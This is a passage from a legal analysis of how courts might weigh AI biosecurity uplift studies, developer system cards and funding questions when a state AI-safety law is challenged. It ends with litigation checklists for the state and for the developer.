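Hong and colleagues released their results as a preprint, a paper posted before journal review. Much of the uplift literature consists of preprints or company reports. That shouldn't make it inadmissible. Under *Daubert*, peer review is helpful but not essential, and the Ninth Circuit has said that unpublished work can be reliable. But a judge has less help than usual in assessing such work. The National Academies chapter describes a case about DNA software in which the court could point to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles, and no single uplift method has nearly that many.

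According to the manual, a judge may have to scrutinize research herself, or ask someone else to, when specialists haven't yet done so. She could appoint a neutral expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, but that would probably take months, so it suits a trial better than an injunction hearing.

Funding will come up too. The Active Site trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder; and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues thank staff at six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for help with design and operations.

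A state's lawyer would point out that the AI industry helped pay for a trial of its own products, and that the trial found no significant effect. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over design or implementation. They also say the advisory board authorized publication, so the lawyer should ask whether the board could have blocked publication of an alarming result.

These are proper questions, but they aren't strong grounds for rejecting the trial. A funder would have found it hard to influence staff who didn't know which samples came from which group, and anyone can check the analysis. If industry money did shape the trial, it more likely did so through the choice of task or the length of the study, so an opposing expert should examine those.

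When the Bendectin case went back to the Ninth Circuit, the judges gave extra weight to research that scientists had done independently of a lawsuit. A trial that the state's lawyers commissioned after the developer sued would not get that extra weight, and its researchers would need other objective support, such as a registered protocol or a published method. A legislature can avoid most of this problem by funding a university to run the trial before it votes on the law.

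### Withheld and classified details

Researchers leave dangerous details out of their papers, and companies leave out commercially sensitive ones. But to keep trials fair, a testifying expert generally has to disclose the facts and data she considered. If the state's expert has read the full scoring guide for a bioweapons exercise, the developer's lawyers are entitled to ask for it.

A judge can protect the hazardous details in an uplift study the way courts routinely protect trade secrets. She can issue a protective order that lets only named lawyers and experts read them, perhaps on a computer with no internet connection, and can seal those parts of the file. She can also close part of a hearing, but must give specific reasons because the public has a right to attend. These tools should work for most uplift studies, since the argument is usually about scores and methods, which both sides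 can discuss without revealing the hazardous details.

Rule 703 also allows an expert to base an opinion on inadmissible material if others in her field would reasonably rely on it. She must still show the other side what she relied on.

Classified evidence is harder to use in court. The federal government can withhold it by claiming the state secrets privilege, but the court then generally excludes it, so the government can't rely on a report it withholds. The Classified Information Procedures Act covers criminal prosecutions, not civil challenges to a law. A state legislature can't declassify evidence, so it would need a federal agency to write a public summary. A judge applying strict scrutiny may give little weight to a summary whose sources nobody in the courtroom can examine.

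### Models that change before judgment

By the time a court rules, nearly every study will concern an old model. A similar problem arose in *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, which the Supreme Court decided five years after the trial judge made his 1999 findings about internet filters. The Court called the old record a serious flaw and sent the case back so that the parties could update it, leaving the law blocked in the meantime.

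Delay is therefore risky for the state. An old positive result still has some value as evidence because a newer model will probably help at least as much, though an expert must defend that assumption for each task. An old null result doesn't help the state, however much models have improved since. When Reflection AI released Beam in November 2026, it reported that the model's capabilities had kept improving with more training and showed "no sign of a plateau". A state could quote that against a developer citing a 2025 trial, but the company was describing its whole set of tests, and better performance at coding or reasoning isn't evidence about biology.

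Experts on both sides must keep up with new research. In a case about a diabetes drug, the judge excluded an expert who hadn't independently reviewed four years of newer studies, all of which found no link to pancreatic cancer. A developer's expert who relied only on the Active Site result would also risk exclusion. For example, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have since outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. That isn't uplift to a novice, but the expert should be able to explain why it doesn't change her opinion.

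Retesting may cost less than it seems. Luca Righetti of METR writes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. A trial of an open-weight model can also stay relevant for years, because anyone can keep an exact copy and people can still download it, whereas a company can withdraw or alter a hosted model overnight.

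The legislature could also require retesting and have the law expire unless new trials support renewal. The Supreme Court has recognized since at least *Carolene Products* (1938) that a law can become invalid when the facts behind it cease to exist, so the state should check those facts itself rather than wait for a developer to do it.

### What developers say about their own models

Developers' statements about their models may persuade a judge who thinks that nobody knows a model better than its maker. Whether the state can use them depends partly on who sues. Under the federal rules, a party's own statement isn't hearsay when its opponent offers it. If Anthropic challenges the example statute, the state can therefore use Anthropic's system cards as evidence against the company. If a trade association or a user sues, the state may need another way to use them, such as calling an expert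 who relies on the cards or arguing that they bear on legislative facts.

A developer can't use this rule to introduce its own reassuring statements. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. To prove that at trial, the company would normally have to call a witness who could explain the test. The state's lawyer would then ask how many of the other 11.1% concerned biology, since the 88.9% figure is an average across many kinds of harm.

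The content of this evidence matters more than how it is admitted. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, the company's category for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution. Anthropic had said much the same about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

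"We cannot rule it out" is an admission of uncertainty. Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model could seriously help a novice. If it estimates the chance at 15%, it can't rule the danger out and adds safeguards, even though it thinks the danger is probably absent. The state has to show at the very least that its causal claim is more likely true than false, and a company can sincerely make this statement when its own estimate is far below that level. The statement also concerns what a model might be able to do, not whether its answers have changed what anyone did.

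Judges have a practical reason not to treat a company's precautions as proof of danger. Righetti advises companies to build safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them, but if judges did this, lawyers would tell their clients to wait, or at least to write less down. Evidence law already addresses this problem by barring plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent. That rule doesn't cover the example statute, but the same reasoning applies.

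Anthropic's June 2026 statement about Mythos 5 is different because it affirmatively claims that the model without safeguards can help well-resourced attackers. The state should certainly offer it as evidence, but it is still a conclusion, and the developer can insist that the judge also read the company's finding on novel weapons. The statement is probably most useful to the state in discovery, where it justifies a demand for the underlying data.

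### A checklist for each side

For the state:

1. Before the vote, fund an independent trial of current models and put the results, including the bad ones, in the legislative record.
2. Say in the law whether the fear is amateurs, trained people or both.
3. Have expert declarations ready on the day the law passes.
4. Write out each opinion an expert will give and name the evidence for it. Drop any opinion that needs a step nobody can support.
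5. Ask for the developers' unpublished studies as soon as discovery opens.
6. Get a protective order early, and don't build the case on anything the other side can't examine.
7. Offer company statements with their context and, where possible, their data.
8. Retest newer models while the case is pending.

For the developer:

1. Seek a preliminary injunction while the state's record is thin.
2. Compare the model, safeguards and people in each study with those in the state's theory, and object wherever they differ.
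3. Challenge particular opinions that outrun the data. An attack on the whole study will usually fail if the method was sound.
4. Don't let an expert turn a null result into proof of safety.
5. Find out what the company's own unpublished trials show before the state does.
6. Disclose who paid for each favorable study and what influence they had.
7. Call the people who wrote the system card to explain what "precautionary" meant and what they knew at the time.
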